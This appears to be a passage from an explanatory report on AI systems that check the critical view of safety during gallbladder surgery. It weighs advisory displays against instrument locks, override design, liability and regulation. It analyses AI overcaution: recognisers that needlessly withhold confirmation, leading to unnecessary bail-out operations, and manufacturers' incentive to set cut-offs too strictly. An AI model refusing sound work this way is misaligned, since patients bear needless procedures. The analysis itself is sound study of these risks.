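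Explanations may even increase confidence without increasing accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), the confidence of clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics rose significantly when they used an AI that explained its predictions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not. This would be harmful for a surgeon who may already be certain about the wrong duct.

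Surgeons can also find a poor explanation convincing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases and could revise their ratings after seeing experts' answers. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Most ratings did not change, but the revisions suggest that the surgeons had accepted plausible reasoning somewhat too readily.

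These findings favour a short message that names the condition and, if the AI cannot judge it, the obstacle. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) makes the related recommendation that estimates of uncertainty should match the thresholds at which a clinician's decision would change. For the critical view, the surgeon's main choice is between dissecting further, getting a clearer look and changing the plan. But none of these studies compared the four displays during an operation, so the case for naming the condition and the obstacle rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence.

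Experiments of this kind also tend to treat a fall in confidence as a failure unless accuracy improves. But a less confident surgeon might look again or call a colleague before making an irreversible cut, and checks are often meant to prompt this. A test of these displays should therefore record what surgeons do next as well as whether they judge the view correctly.

Surgeons would need practice with any display. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) evaluated a tool for planning nurses' shifts. One participant did not understand the AI's advice at first, and another felt more confident by the third use. The average surgeon in Tel Aviv would need about three months to get from a first operation with the display to a third, so it would be better to practise on recordings, including some in which the AI is wrong. Surgeons could also see how often the AI's answers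 had matched expert review in their own hospital, since *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* suggests that feedback on an AI's performance can influence people more than its stated confidence.

### Learning from the AI after the operation

An AI's answers can also change how surgeons operate when surgeons see them after the operation, with time to watch the video. The main evidence is the Tel Aviv campaign, which Fried and colleagues reported in *Annals of Surgery* in September 2024. The department heads announced their 75% target at two meetings, where surgeons and trainees learned to use the platform. Surgeons could then see their own results and the departments' overall results on a phone or computer.

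By the platform's measure, the share of operations that reached the CVS rose from 39% before the campaign to 59% during it and 69% afterwards, and was 76% in the final month. The study had no comparison group, and several of its authors have ties to Theator, which made the platform.

There is also reason to doubt that the dissections improved as much as the scores. Almost all of the gain came from the two-structure condition, which rose from 42% to 75%, while the other two barely changed. The platform tended to mark this condition as missed if the surgeon dissected after dividing the first structure, so surgeons could have raised their scores by dividing both structures before dissecting further, without exposing the anatomy any better beforehand. Experts have since rated the same 279 videos, so comparing their ratings of videos from before and after the campaign would show how much the dissections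 improved.

It is also uncertain whether the improvement will last. At the meeting where Fried presented the results, the surgeon Abe Fingerhut asked how much of the change was a Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is watching. Fried replied that the platform is permanent and that surgeons will get monthly reports, plus an alert if their rate starts to fall. Permanent monitoring could make a temporary effect last. But the study followed the departments for only three months after the campaign, and in Strasbourg much of the early gain from the five-second pause had disappeared within a year.

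Feedback after surgery comes too late to help the patient whose operation the surgeon is reviewing, but it avoids some of the problems of advice during surgery. A wrong answer cannot mislead anyone into cutting, and a surgeon who disagrees can check the recording.

### Two trials in operating rooms

A randomised trial in Toronto, University Health Network's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (NCT07186803), is testing AI advice during surgery. Its registry entry describes a plan for ten surgeons or fellows and 50 patients at two hospitals. The researchers randomly assign each surgeon to perform five operations either with or without AI.

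Surgeons in the AI group can use two models, which a research coordinator runs on a separate monitor. According to University Health Network, GoNoGoNet colours safe areas for dissection green and unsafe ones red, while DeepCVS gives written feedback on each of the three CVS conditions. Surgeons can switch between the models or turn them off.

The main outcome is whether the surgeon achieves the critical view. Expert surgeons will judge this from recordings, so the result won't depend on the operating surgeon's own word, and they won't know which operations used AI. The researchers will also measure how often surgeons dissect in the safe area, ask them what they think of the AI and review patients' records 30 days after surgery.

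The Toronto trial is too small to detect anything but a very large effect. If AI raised the share of complete views from 16% to 44%, as happened with the pause in Strasbourg, a trial would need about 40 operations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and more still because operations by the same surgeon tend to be similar. The Toronto plan implies about 25 in each group. The trial also tests both models together, so a good result would not show whether the coloured areas or the written feedback had helped. The coordinator's notes on each operation may be more informative, particularly if they record what surgeons did when DeepCVS reported a missing condition.

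University Health Network planned to finish the trial by 30 July 2026. The entry, which the network last updated in January 2026, lists the trial as still recruiting and contains no results.

A second trial, IHU Strasbourg's *Smart Intraoperative Reminder to Implement Safety Principles in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, is testing CVS-Notifier, simpler software that reminds the surgeon to verify the critical view before dividing the cystic duct. It doesn't judge the view, so it cannot falsely confirm it or give surgeons a verdict to dispute. If most surgeons achieve the critical view with the reminder alone, researchers will have to show that an AI's verdicts add enough benefit to justify its errors.

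## Should the AI be able to block the step, or only decline to confirm it?

A surgeon can ignore a message on a screen. If the AI also controlled the clip applier, the surgeon would have to pass its check or override it before going on. That might stop a surgeon who is certain but wrong, but it would also obstruct the operation whenever the AI refused by mistake. Whether blocking the step is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what surgeons do when it stops them.

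### Four designs

A cautious design never confirms the view and only points out conditions that look unmet. Xiang and colleagues' system gives such alerts, but it also confirms the view. IHU Strasbourg's CVS-Notifier is more cautious still and only reminds the surgeon to check. An AI that never confirms the view cannot confirm it falsely, even when the surgeon wants a yes.

But surgeons may come to treat silence as approval, and Xiang and colleagues' alerts fail to flag about half of the missing conditions. The same model confirmed at most about one in ten incomplete views, so a surgeon who relied on silence would be misled far more often than one who waited for confirmation. A message that doesn't interrupt is also easy to miss, although *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of prescribing software, found good results in every study of such passive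 alerts. None of those studies was randomised.

In a second design, the AI reports a probability and leaves the decision to the surgeon. The models in the SAGES challenge work this way, and Xiang and colleagues point out that the challenge left open how to turn their scores into a decision. This design is attractive because the right cut-off differs between patients. In judging how much a needless delay would matter, the surgeon can consider facts that a fixed cut-off ignores, such as whether the X-ray machine is already in the room or whether the patient is too frail for a longer anaesthetic.

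The design also returns the decision to the person whose judgment the check is supposed to test. A surgeon who is convinced that the dissection is finished can decide that 60% is good enough. Surgeons in Tel Aviv often claimed a view that experts rejected, so many surgeons would probably accept a low threshold.

The third design confirms only what it can verify, and otherwise prompts the surgeon to keep checking. This is the main function of Xiang and colleagues' system. They describe it as a second check and an aid to documentation, and write that a confirmation "does not authorize clipping or division". A confirmation from such a system should be some evidence that the checkpoint has been met, and a mistaken refusal does little harm because the surgeon can still go ahead.

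A correct refusal may achieve nothing if the surgeon is already certain. The surgeons in Way and colleagues' series explained away X-rays that showed the injury, and a surgeon that certain could also explain away "not confirmed". The design helps most when the surgeon already has some doubt. With current recognisers and a strict error limit, the AI would rarely confirm anything.

The fourth design keeps the clip applier locked until the AI verifies the view or someone overrides it. It is the only one of the four that makes an overconfident surgeon stop. It would also keep working once surgeons were used to it, unlike the five-second pause in Strasbourg, which surgeons seem to have gradually abandoned. None of the systems in Tel Aviv, Toronto or Strasbourg controls an instrument, but the design is technically realistic because some surgical staplers can already block their own firing.

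A lock tied to the certified rule would have held the applier in 95% of the SAGES test videos, including most of those with a complete view, so surgeons would override it in nearly every operation. Locking only when an alert reports a missing condition would be less disruptive, but at the false-alert rates that Xiang and colleagues measured, it would still hold the applier in between 9% and 23% of complete views. The alerts also miss so much that the lock would often fail to engage when the surgeon most needed it.

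### What hard stops have done elsewhere in medicine

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a hard stop against a dangerous drug combination, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began in 2006. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners either to this usual practice or to a pop-up window that blocked the order. Clinicians could get past the pop-up by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

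The pop-up changed prescribing. Clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the control group would have seen an alert. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

It also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no resulting harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial early. The board had originally questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals afterwards relied on a call from a pharmacist.

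The software in this trial had only to detect that a patient had orders for both drugs, which is a simple task. It still caused delays, because some patients needed the drug it blocked. A lock based on the critical view would have the same problem and would also make errors in judging the anatomy. The trial did not establish whether the alert prevented any bleeding, so we don't know whether it did more good than harm.

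TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review by Yale researchers of 32 articles on hard stops in electronic health records. Clinicians' delivery of care improved in 11 of the 15 studies that measured it, and patients' health improved in half of the studies that measured it. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason, and three favoured hard stops. None compared how often the two caused harm, which the designer of a surgical lock would most want to know.

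Some clinicians in these studies found ways to avoid the stops. After one hospital made doctors state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, some stopped using the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. A surgeon used to writing "CVS achieved" might also try to get around a lock.

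Barcode systems for giving medicines show how common such workarounds can become. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software checks that they match. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed 5,793 doses in Dutch hospitals and found workarounds in 66% of them (*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, 2018). The most common was not scanning at all, and another was not scanning the patient because they had no wristband. The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when a nurse used a workaround. Workarounds may have caused some of the errors, but a busy or badly organised ward could also lead to both workarounds and errors.

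*Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and Telles, 2008) had earlier examined the problem through observation, interviews and records of overrides. It identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to the protocol for the Dutch study, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. For example, some staff attached patients' barcodes to the computer cart, so a successful scan no longer showed that the nurse was with the right patient. Surgical staff might similarly try different camera angles until the AI allowed the step.

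*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which covers the same 5,793 doses, reports that the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high in the late evening round as in the morning. If surgeons behaved similarly, they would bypass a lock most often at night, when they also have fewer colleagues to consult.

The closest existing equivalent to a lock on a clip applier is in surgical staplers, which seal tissue with rows of staples and cut between them. On one stapler for the da Vinci Xi robot, software measures how far the jaws have closed and disables firing until they have closed completely. In 113 robotic bowel operations, surgeons clamped 643 times and fired 570 times, and the software prompted surgeons to improve the clamp in about one operation in three. No firing stopped partway. The lock is usually easy to clear. In the manufacturer's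 records, when the jaws were at least 80% closed on the first attempt, a second attempt with the clamp held for 15 seconds closed them fully more than 90% of the time.

A surgeon can accept this lock because it relies on a physical measurement and seldom causes a long delay. But the critical view is a matter of judgment, and trained experts often disagree about it. Getting the AI to confirm it might take another twenty minutes of dissection beside the main duct.

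Surgeons can switch from a stapler that slows them down to one that doesn't. *Comparing the effect of laparoscopic and robotic stapling on clinical outcomes* describes a robotic stapler that waits about 20 seconds before firing while it measures the tissue. In 2023 the surgeons in that study switched to staplers without the delay, at first because of a supply problem and later by preference, though the delay may not have been the reason. If an AI locked a clip applier, the surgeon could similarly ask for an ordinary one.

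Even when a stapler allows the surgeon to fire, the result can be bad. In *Robotic stapler use*, Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021) analysed 225 reports of problems with robotic staplers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration. In one, a patient died after a staple line failed, although the stapler had produced no error message during the first operation. The reports mostly concern malfunctions, not locks working as intended, and nobody knows how many uses went well. When devices failed during surgery, surgeons switched to a conventional stapler in 31 cases and to open surgery in 14.

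### Where a refusal can lead

A surgeon who cannot reach the critical view can finish the operation or get more information in several ways, each with its own risks. Visconti-Lopez and co-authors recommend most of the options below as safety measures.

| What the surgeon can do | How it helps | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Image the ducts | Shows where the main duct runs | Takes time; the surgeon may misread the image; the usual X-ray requires a small cut in what the surgeon thinks is the cystic duct |
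| Call a colleague | Brings in someone who has not settled on an answer | Prolongs the anaesthetic; the colleague may be unavailable or may accept the surgeon's account |
| Remove only part of the gallbladder | Avoids dissecting near the main duct | Bile leak, stones left behind, sometimes another operation later |
| Start from the far end of the gallbladder | Approaches the ducts from a different direction | In dense scar, the surgeon can follow the wrong layer into the main duct or a large vessel |
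| Convert to open surgery | Allows the surgeon to feel the tissue and control bleeding directly | More pain, slower recovery, wound infection and hernia; the surgeon may have little experience of open operations |
| Drain the gallbladder and operate later | Gives the inflammation time to settle | A drain to live with, a second procedure, and possibly more infection in the meantime |

These risks are worth taking when dissection has become dangerous. If the view was complete and the AI failed to recognise it, the patient faces them without benefit. An open operation also may not reveal a mistake, as Way and colleagues' series showed.

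Checks seem to influence these choices. In Strasbourg, bail-outs became about twice as common after the talk on pausing before the clip, and some were probably wise. But if an AI refused far more often than a careful surgeon would, patients could end up having procedures they did not need.

A small amount of this sort of harm would cancel out the benefit. In 1,000 operations like those in Tel Aviv, the AI platform used there would withhold confirmation about 448 times. Suppose all three expected major injuries would occur among the incomplete views, the platform catches 86% of those views, and a refusal always prevents the injury. The refusals would then prevent about 2.6 injuries, so the check would do more harm than good if more than about one refusal in 170 led to an equally serious harm. In the Pennsylvania trial, about one alert in 50 led to a delay that the ethics board considered serious,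 although those delays did not injure anyone.

Surgeons can ignore an advisory refusal, which limits the harm when the AI is wrong but also means it will prevent fewer injuries. With a hard stop, much depends on how quickly the surgeon can get past it.

If the AI refuses to confirm the checkpoint, the surgeon has good reason to first rinse the area, view the triangle from behind or ask a colleague to look, because these steps are quick and do not commit the surgeon to anything. The surgeon should not remove only part of the gallbladder because of a refusal alone, but should first have found that continuing is unsafe, whatever the AI's answer.

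### An inflamed gallbladder that starts to bleed

Suppose a surgeon is operating on an acutely inflamed gallbladder. The surgeon has cleared the triangle and sees two structures entering the gallbladder, but a small vessel tears and blood covers the cystic plate. The surgeon presses gauze on it for a few minutes, and the bleeding slows. The surgeon rinses the area and sees that thick tissue still covers the plate, but thinks the anatomy is obvious anyway and wants to clip both structures and finish.

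If the recogniser judged everything correctly, the four designs might respond like this:

| Design | While blood hides the plate | After rinsing |
|---|---|---|
| Never confirms | "Cystic plate not shown" | "Cystic plate not shown" |
| Reports a probability | "CVS 40%" | "CVS 10%" |
| Confirms only what it can verify | "Cannot assess cystic plate: blood in view" | "Not met: tissue covers cystic plate" |
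| Holds the clip applier | Locked | Locked |

The first design correctly identifies the condition, but it gives the same message whether the problem is blood or unfinished dissection. If the problem were blood, a surgeon who took the message as advice to dissect further would be dissecting in pooled blood.

The probability changes, but 40% may look too reassuring to someone planning to cut, given that the AI can't see any of the plate. Only the drop to 10% gives a fairly clear warning.

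The third design gives the surgeon the most useful information at both points, first by suggesting clearing the view and then by identifying an unmet condition. The surgeon could then free more of the gallbladder from the liver if the tissue allows it. Otherwise, the surgeon could call a colleague, image the ducts or remove part of the gallbladder. But nothing prevents the surgeon from clipping straight away.

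The lock could be dangerous while the vessel is bleeding, because surgeons also use clips to stop bleeding. If pressure fails and the surgeon can see the torn vessel, the patient may need a clip within seconds. But a surgeon who hurriedly clips in a pool of blood can catch the main duct by mistake, so a short delay might also protect the patient. When blood blocks the view, the software has no good way to distinguish these two situations.

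The case for a lock is much better after rinsing, when the bleeding is under control, there is time to think, and a condition is visibly unmet. A lock could then make an overconfident surgeon reconsider at little risk to the patient. But it would need to distinguish this situation from the earlier one, and the tests so far offer little evidence that recognisers can do that.

### How to design the override

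A user can get past a soft stop alone. The Yale review defines a hard stop as one that either blocks the action completely or requires a third party to release it. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of calling a pharmacist or medical specialist. For a locked clip applier, the third party would probably be another surgeon. That might work well on a weekday morning, but at three in the morning the nearest surgeon could be half an hour away.

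An override for gallbladder surgery should therefore depend on the situation. For bleeding, the surgeon needs a release that works with a single press, without an explanation. It could expire after a minute or two, so that a release meant for a torn vessel did not also unlock the applier for the cystic duct. If the AI has evidence that the checkpoint is not met and nothing is urgent, the system could require the surgeon to say aloud which condition is missing and why it is reasonable to continue, for example because an X-ray has shown the ducts. This takes a few seconds and gives the assistant a chance to disagree.

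A "cannot tell" answer should not lock the clip applier, because a smeared lens isn't evidence of an unsafe dissection. But a surgeon could then keep the applier unlocked by leaving the lens dirty. A hospital could look for this by checking whether some surgeons get an unusual number of "cannot tell" answers just before clipping.

It might also be better to lock the scissors than the clip applier. A clip on the wrong duct can do damage, but the surgeon can often remove it, whereas nobody can undo a cut. The surgeon could still use clips to stop bleeding, and the check would come just before the irreversible step. But ordinary scissors, like ordinary clip appliers, have no software to lock them. If the software crashes, the instruments should work as usual and the screen should show that the check is off.

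Most importantly, an override should unlock the instrument without changing the AI's answer. The display and the record should still read "not met", with the surgeon's reason beside it. If the instrument unlocked only when the AI answered "met", every surgeon in a hurry would have a reason to push the AI to confirm something it had not verified.

The hospital would then have to monitor how often surgeons use the override. If they override nine locks out of ten, the lock mostly adds a step before clipping. According to TechTarget, the better-accepted hard stops in the Yale review were designed with users and revised several times, and complaints about them got quick responses. One study also suggested that clinicians accepted its hard stops because they were rare.

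For now, the third design is the best of the four, provided that it also names the missing condition or the obstacle. The recognisers refuse needlessly too often to justify a lock, and they have had too little testing in operations where a lock could be dangerous. Once the error rates improve, a soft stop on clear evidence of "not met" would be sensible to test next. The case for a hard stop would be much stronger if a trial showed that surgeons often ignored correct refusals and that a recogniser rarely refused by mistake, including on inflamed gallbladders.

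### Robots that clip and cut by themselves

When the AI is also the surgeon, declining to confirm a step has the same effect as blocking it. If a robot will not cut until it has verified the view, the operation stops when it declines to confirm that view.

Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robots trained with AI have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) reports that one of these systems, SRT-H, operated on pig gallbladders outside the body. Such organs have no circulation, so they cannot bleed in the way that makes stopping an operation difficult. Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, describes another recent experiment in which humanoid robots removed gallbladders from live pigs, but surgeons controlled the robots throughout.

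Jacobs uses a scale of robot autonomy from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the robot needs no supervision. At level 2 a person assigns the robot particular tasks, at level 3 the person chooses a strategy for the robot to carry out, and at level 4 the robot makes decisions under supervision. Jacobs places robot-assisted surgery at level 4, which may be true of some experimental systems. In ordinary robotic gallbladder surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments continuously, which is level 1.

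At level 2, the clip is a natural place for the robot to return control. The robot could dissect, show the view from both sides and wait for a surgeon to approve the cut. At level 4, the robot would decide for itself unless the supervisor stepped in. Either way, the usual roles are reversed, because the human has to confirm a view that the robot would act on. A supervisor who has watched the robot get it right many times may approve the next view without really looking, as some surgical teams do with checklists.

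Unless a robot hands over to a person, its software also has to turn the probability into a decision to cut or stop. As with confirmations, that decision should weigh the harm of a false confirmation against the harm of a needless stop, but both harms are different here. A false confirmation is more dangerous with an unsupervised robot than with an advisory check, because there is no surgeon who might notice the error before the cut. The robot should therefore require a higher probability. A needless stop may cause only a few minutes' delay if a surgeon is standing beside the patient, but it could be much worse if the supervisor is in another city or watching several operations.

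The robot also needs to stop safely. If it is pressing on a bleeding vessel, letting go or withdrawing the camera would be harmful. It should keep the pressure on, hold the view steady and call for help, while leaving the duct uncut. Designers would have to test this separately, since a robot that is good at recognising an incomplete view may still stop unsafely.

Deciding who or what should check the robot's view is harder. If the same model guides the dissection and judges the result, one mistake can corrupt both. The robot might dissect the wrong duct and then identify it as the right one, as the surgeons in Way and colleagues' videos did. A separate recognition model would offer some protection, particularly if it were trained on different videos. It could still make the same mistake if the anatomy would mislead most observers, human or machine.

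A supervising surgeon may still be right when the robot is wrong, so there has to be a way to continue. The surgeon could look at the anatomy, then take over the instruments and make the cut. Ordering the robot to cut a duct it could not identify would be a much worse override, because it would give the robot permission but no new evidence.

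## Who answers for a false confirmation, a refusal or an override?

A patient whose bile duct was cut might sue the surgeon, the hospital or the company that made the AI. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) calls liability for surgical AI an open question, and Jacobs warns that it could become unclear whether the surgeon, hospital, manufacturer or programmer is responsible.

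Ordinary malpractice law is the starting point. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), patients in both the United States and Germany must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. A doctor breaches the duty by failing to do what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the case.

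### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, so researchers test invented cases on members of the public. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment with 1,334 mock jurors, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Each juror read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and the researchers varied what they told jurors about an AI that had examined the same scan.

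| What the mock jurors heard | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are wrong | 49% | 73% |

The AI's agreement did not clearly help the radiologist, since the drop from 56% to 50% could be due to chance. Its disagreement clearly hurt the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist, though less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that without this information people may assume AI gets everything right.

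The last row closely matches the critical view, because half of the Tel Aviv platform's refusals were wrong by the experts' standard. A surgeon who is sued after overruling such a refusal would want the jury to know how often the AI's refusals were wrong, but a hospital that had never compared its AI with expert review could not supply that figure.

How a doctor uses the AI can also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after it. A surgeon could similarly state a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, then look again after a refusal.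 However, this may reduce blame more than mistakes. In the heart-sound study, physicians who had to form their own view first were no more accurate overall.

Other experiments concern treatment, which is closer to a surgeon's decision to cut. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 American adults read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice scored 5.77 and rejecting it scored 3.87, the highest and lowest of the four ratings. When the AI recommended the larger dose, accepting its advice scored 5.09 and rejecting it scored 4.55.

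Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and found the same order but a much smaller gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice (5.45 versus 4.74). They also tested 248 German physicians, because German courts draw their experts from that profession. The physicians rated accepting standard advice 6.03 and rejecting it 5.31.

A refusal to confirm the critical view resembles standard advice, because the guidelines already tell surgeons to complete the view before clipping. A surgeon who overrules a correct refusal departs from both the AI and the guidelines. In the experiments, participants consistently judged doctors more harshly for rejecting sound, conventional advice. These results cannot predict verdicts, because the participants read short summaries and heard no opposing experts.

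### The AI confirms an incomplete view

If the AI answers "met" and the surgeon then clips and cuts the wrong duct, the surgeon is still the most exposed to liability, since SAGES leaves the final decision with the operating surgeon. An expert witness would watch the video and ask whether a competent surgeon would have noticed a problem, such as tissue still covering the cystic plate. If so, the AI's agreement is a weak defence. The surgeon has a better defence if a qualified colleague might also have accepted the view.

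The hospital may be liable for the surgeons it employs, and it can also be at fault itself. A patient's lawyer would ask whether the hospital had used the system on inflamed gallbladders after seeing tests only on easy ones, or had failed to notice that the system's accuracy had dropped.

A patient suing the manufacturer would usually have to show a defect in the product or its warnings. One false confirmation does not prove a defect if the company disclosed a realistic error rate. The company could also cite a warning like Xiang and colleagues', that a confirmation does not authorise clipping, though this would be less persuasive if the screen turned green at that moment. If the surgeon had already decided to cut, the confirmation may not have caused the injury.

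European patients will soon have a stronger legal position against manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. In the United States, a patient's ability to sue the manufacturer depends partly on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that full premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. Manufacturers generally lack that protection for devices cleared as similar to existing ones.

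### The surgeon overrules a refusal

If the AI withholds confirmation but the surgeon proceeds and cuts the wrong duct, the manufacturer is in a much better legal position, while the surgeon is in a worse one because the patient's lawyer can show the jury a warning that the surgeon ignored.

That warning will look stronger to a jury than it did during the operation, because the jury will hear only about a patient who was injured. In operations like those in Tel Aviv, the risk of a major injury would be only about 0.6% when the platform refused to confirm, compared with 0.3% overall, even if every such injury involved an incomplete view. More than 99% of patients with the same warning would have had no such injury.

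The surgeon's reason for proceeding therefore matters. Going ahead because an X-ray had shown the ducts, or because a vessel was bleeding, is much easier to defend than going ahead because the anatomy seemed obvious. A reason recorded during the operation is also more credible than one given after the patient complains.

The hospital could share the blame if it did nothing despite knowing that surgeons routinely overrode the AI. The manufacturer could too, if the AI refused needlessly so often that surgeons had sensibly stopped paying attention. The patient would still have to show that heeding the refusal would probably have prevented the injury. It might not have, because further dissection can also damage a duct.

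### A needless refusal leads to a harmful bail-out

In the third case, the critical view is complete but the AI refuses to confirm it. The surgeon removes only part of the gallbladder, and the patient develops a bile leak and needs another procedure.

The surgeon took a recognised precaution and followed conventional-sounding advice, which the mock jurors and German physicians tended to find reasonable. The surgeon's defence would be weak only if they bailed out solely because the AI refused. The hospital's position would depend on what it had told surgeons to do after a refusal. The manufacturer could reply that it had disclosed how often the system refuses needlessly. Because a bail-out looks like caution, the patient might never learn that the refusal was wrong.

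This patient therefore has the weakest claim of the three, which gives manufacturers a reason to make their systems too strict. A false confirmation could get the manufacturer sued, while needless refusals mostly harm patients and hospitals. A manufacturer that set the cut-off by its own legal risk would give too little weight to W, the harm from a needless withholding.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, told Penn State that the legal risk of disagreeing with AI pushes radiologists to agree with it, and that patients then bear the burden of extra tests. Surgeons have a similar incentive to comply with AI, and in gallbladder surgery the burden on the patient could be a second operation.

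### Is the software a medical device?

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (last revised 29 January 2026). The software must not analyse medical images, and it must work with ordinary medical information, such as test results or guidelines. It must also support the doctor's judgment without directing it, and let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendation.

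A CVS recogniser fails the first condition because it analyses images of the patient's anatomy. It would probably fail the last one too, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is critical and urgent. The FDA also notes that urgency increases automation bias. Adding an explanation to the screen would not exempt the product.

Under the same rule, software that only tidies up the surgeon's dictation for the operative note might be exempt, but software that fills in the three conditions from the video for use in the patient's care would not be. A company could sell a recogniser purely for training and argue that it has no clinical purpose, but Mascagni and colleagues caution that hospitals do not always use products for the purpose stated in their documentation.

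The FDA might classify a CVS check as it did a related product, software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports that a final order put this software in class II, for moderate-risk devices, with special controls against problems such as algorithm failure and false positives. A CVS check may need closer scrutiny, since a surgeon could act on a mistake within seconds.

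Many class II devices reach the market because they resemble an earlier device. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that manufacturers can use this route to add significant features without rigorous review. It cites a study in which recalls of AI devices mostly involved recently authorised products with poor clinical validation.

The rules for conversational assistants are unfinished. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed approach weighs how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An assistant that only advises would rate low on independence but high on harm, while one that locked the clip applier would rate higher on independence.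 According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027. It also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft, which covers marketing submissions for AI-enabled devices and how companies manage the devices throughout their life.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software in class III, the highest class, if it informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. An AI check before a surgeon cuts a duct could plausibly fall there. The EU's AI Act (2024) also treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, as class III requires.

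Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them. That person must be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and decide not to use the system. A hard stop that no one can release would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the surgeon could disregard a "not met" without the system changing it to "met". As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

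No CVS product appears to be authorised in either market. Mascagni and colleagues discuss several research systems in their June 2026 review but no authorised one, though the review could have missed a recent product. Regulators have allowed software with some of the same abilities. Fierce Biotech's *Asensus expands its surgical AI vision with European approval* describes a robotic surgery system that can digitally tag parts of the patient's anatomy during an operation. Tagging a structure is a more modest task than confirming that the surgeon has finished the dissection.

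### What a stored "not confirmed" changes

A hospital that stores the AI's answers gives surgeons a reason to be careful, because someone may later ask why they clipped after a refusal. Recording alone may achieve little, though. In Strasbourg, surgeons knew the department filmed their operations, yet they achieved the critical view in only 15% of the first year's operations. A record probably deters careless clipping only if surgeons expect someone to look at it.

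It also gives them a reason to switch the AI off, because a surgeon who intends to clip regardless of the AI's answer may be legally safer without it. Suppose such an operation ends in an injury after an incomplete view. At the Tel Aviv platform's error rates, the AI would have refused in 86% of such cases and confirmed in the rest. If jurors reacted as they did to the brain bleed, about 70% would side with the patient, compared with 56% if no AI had been involved.

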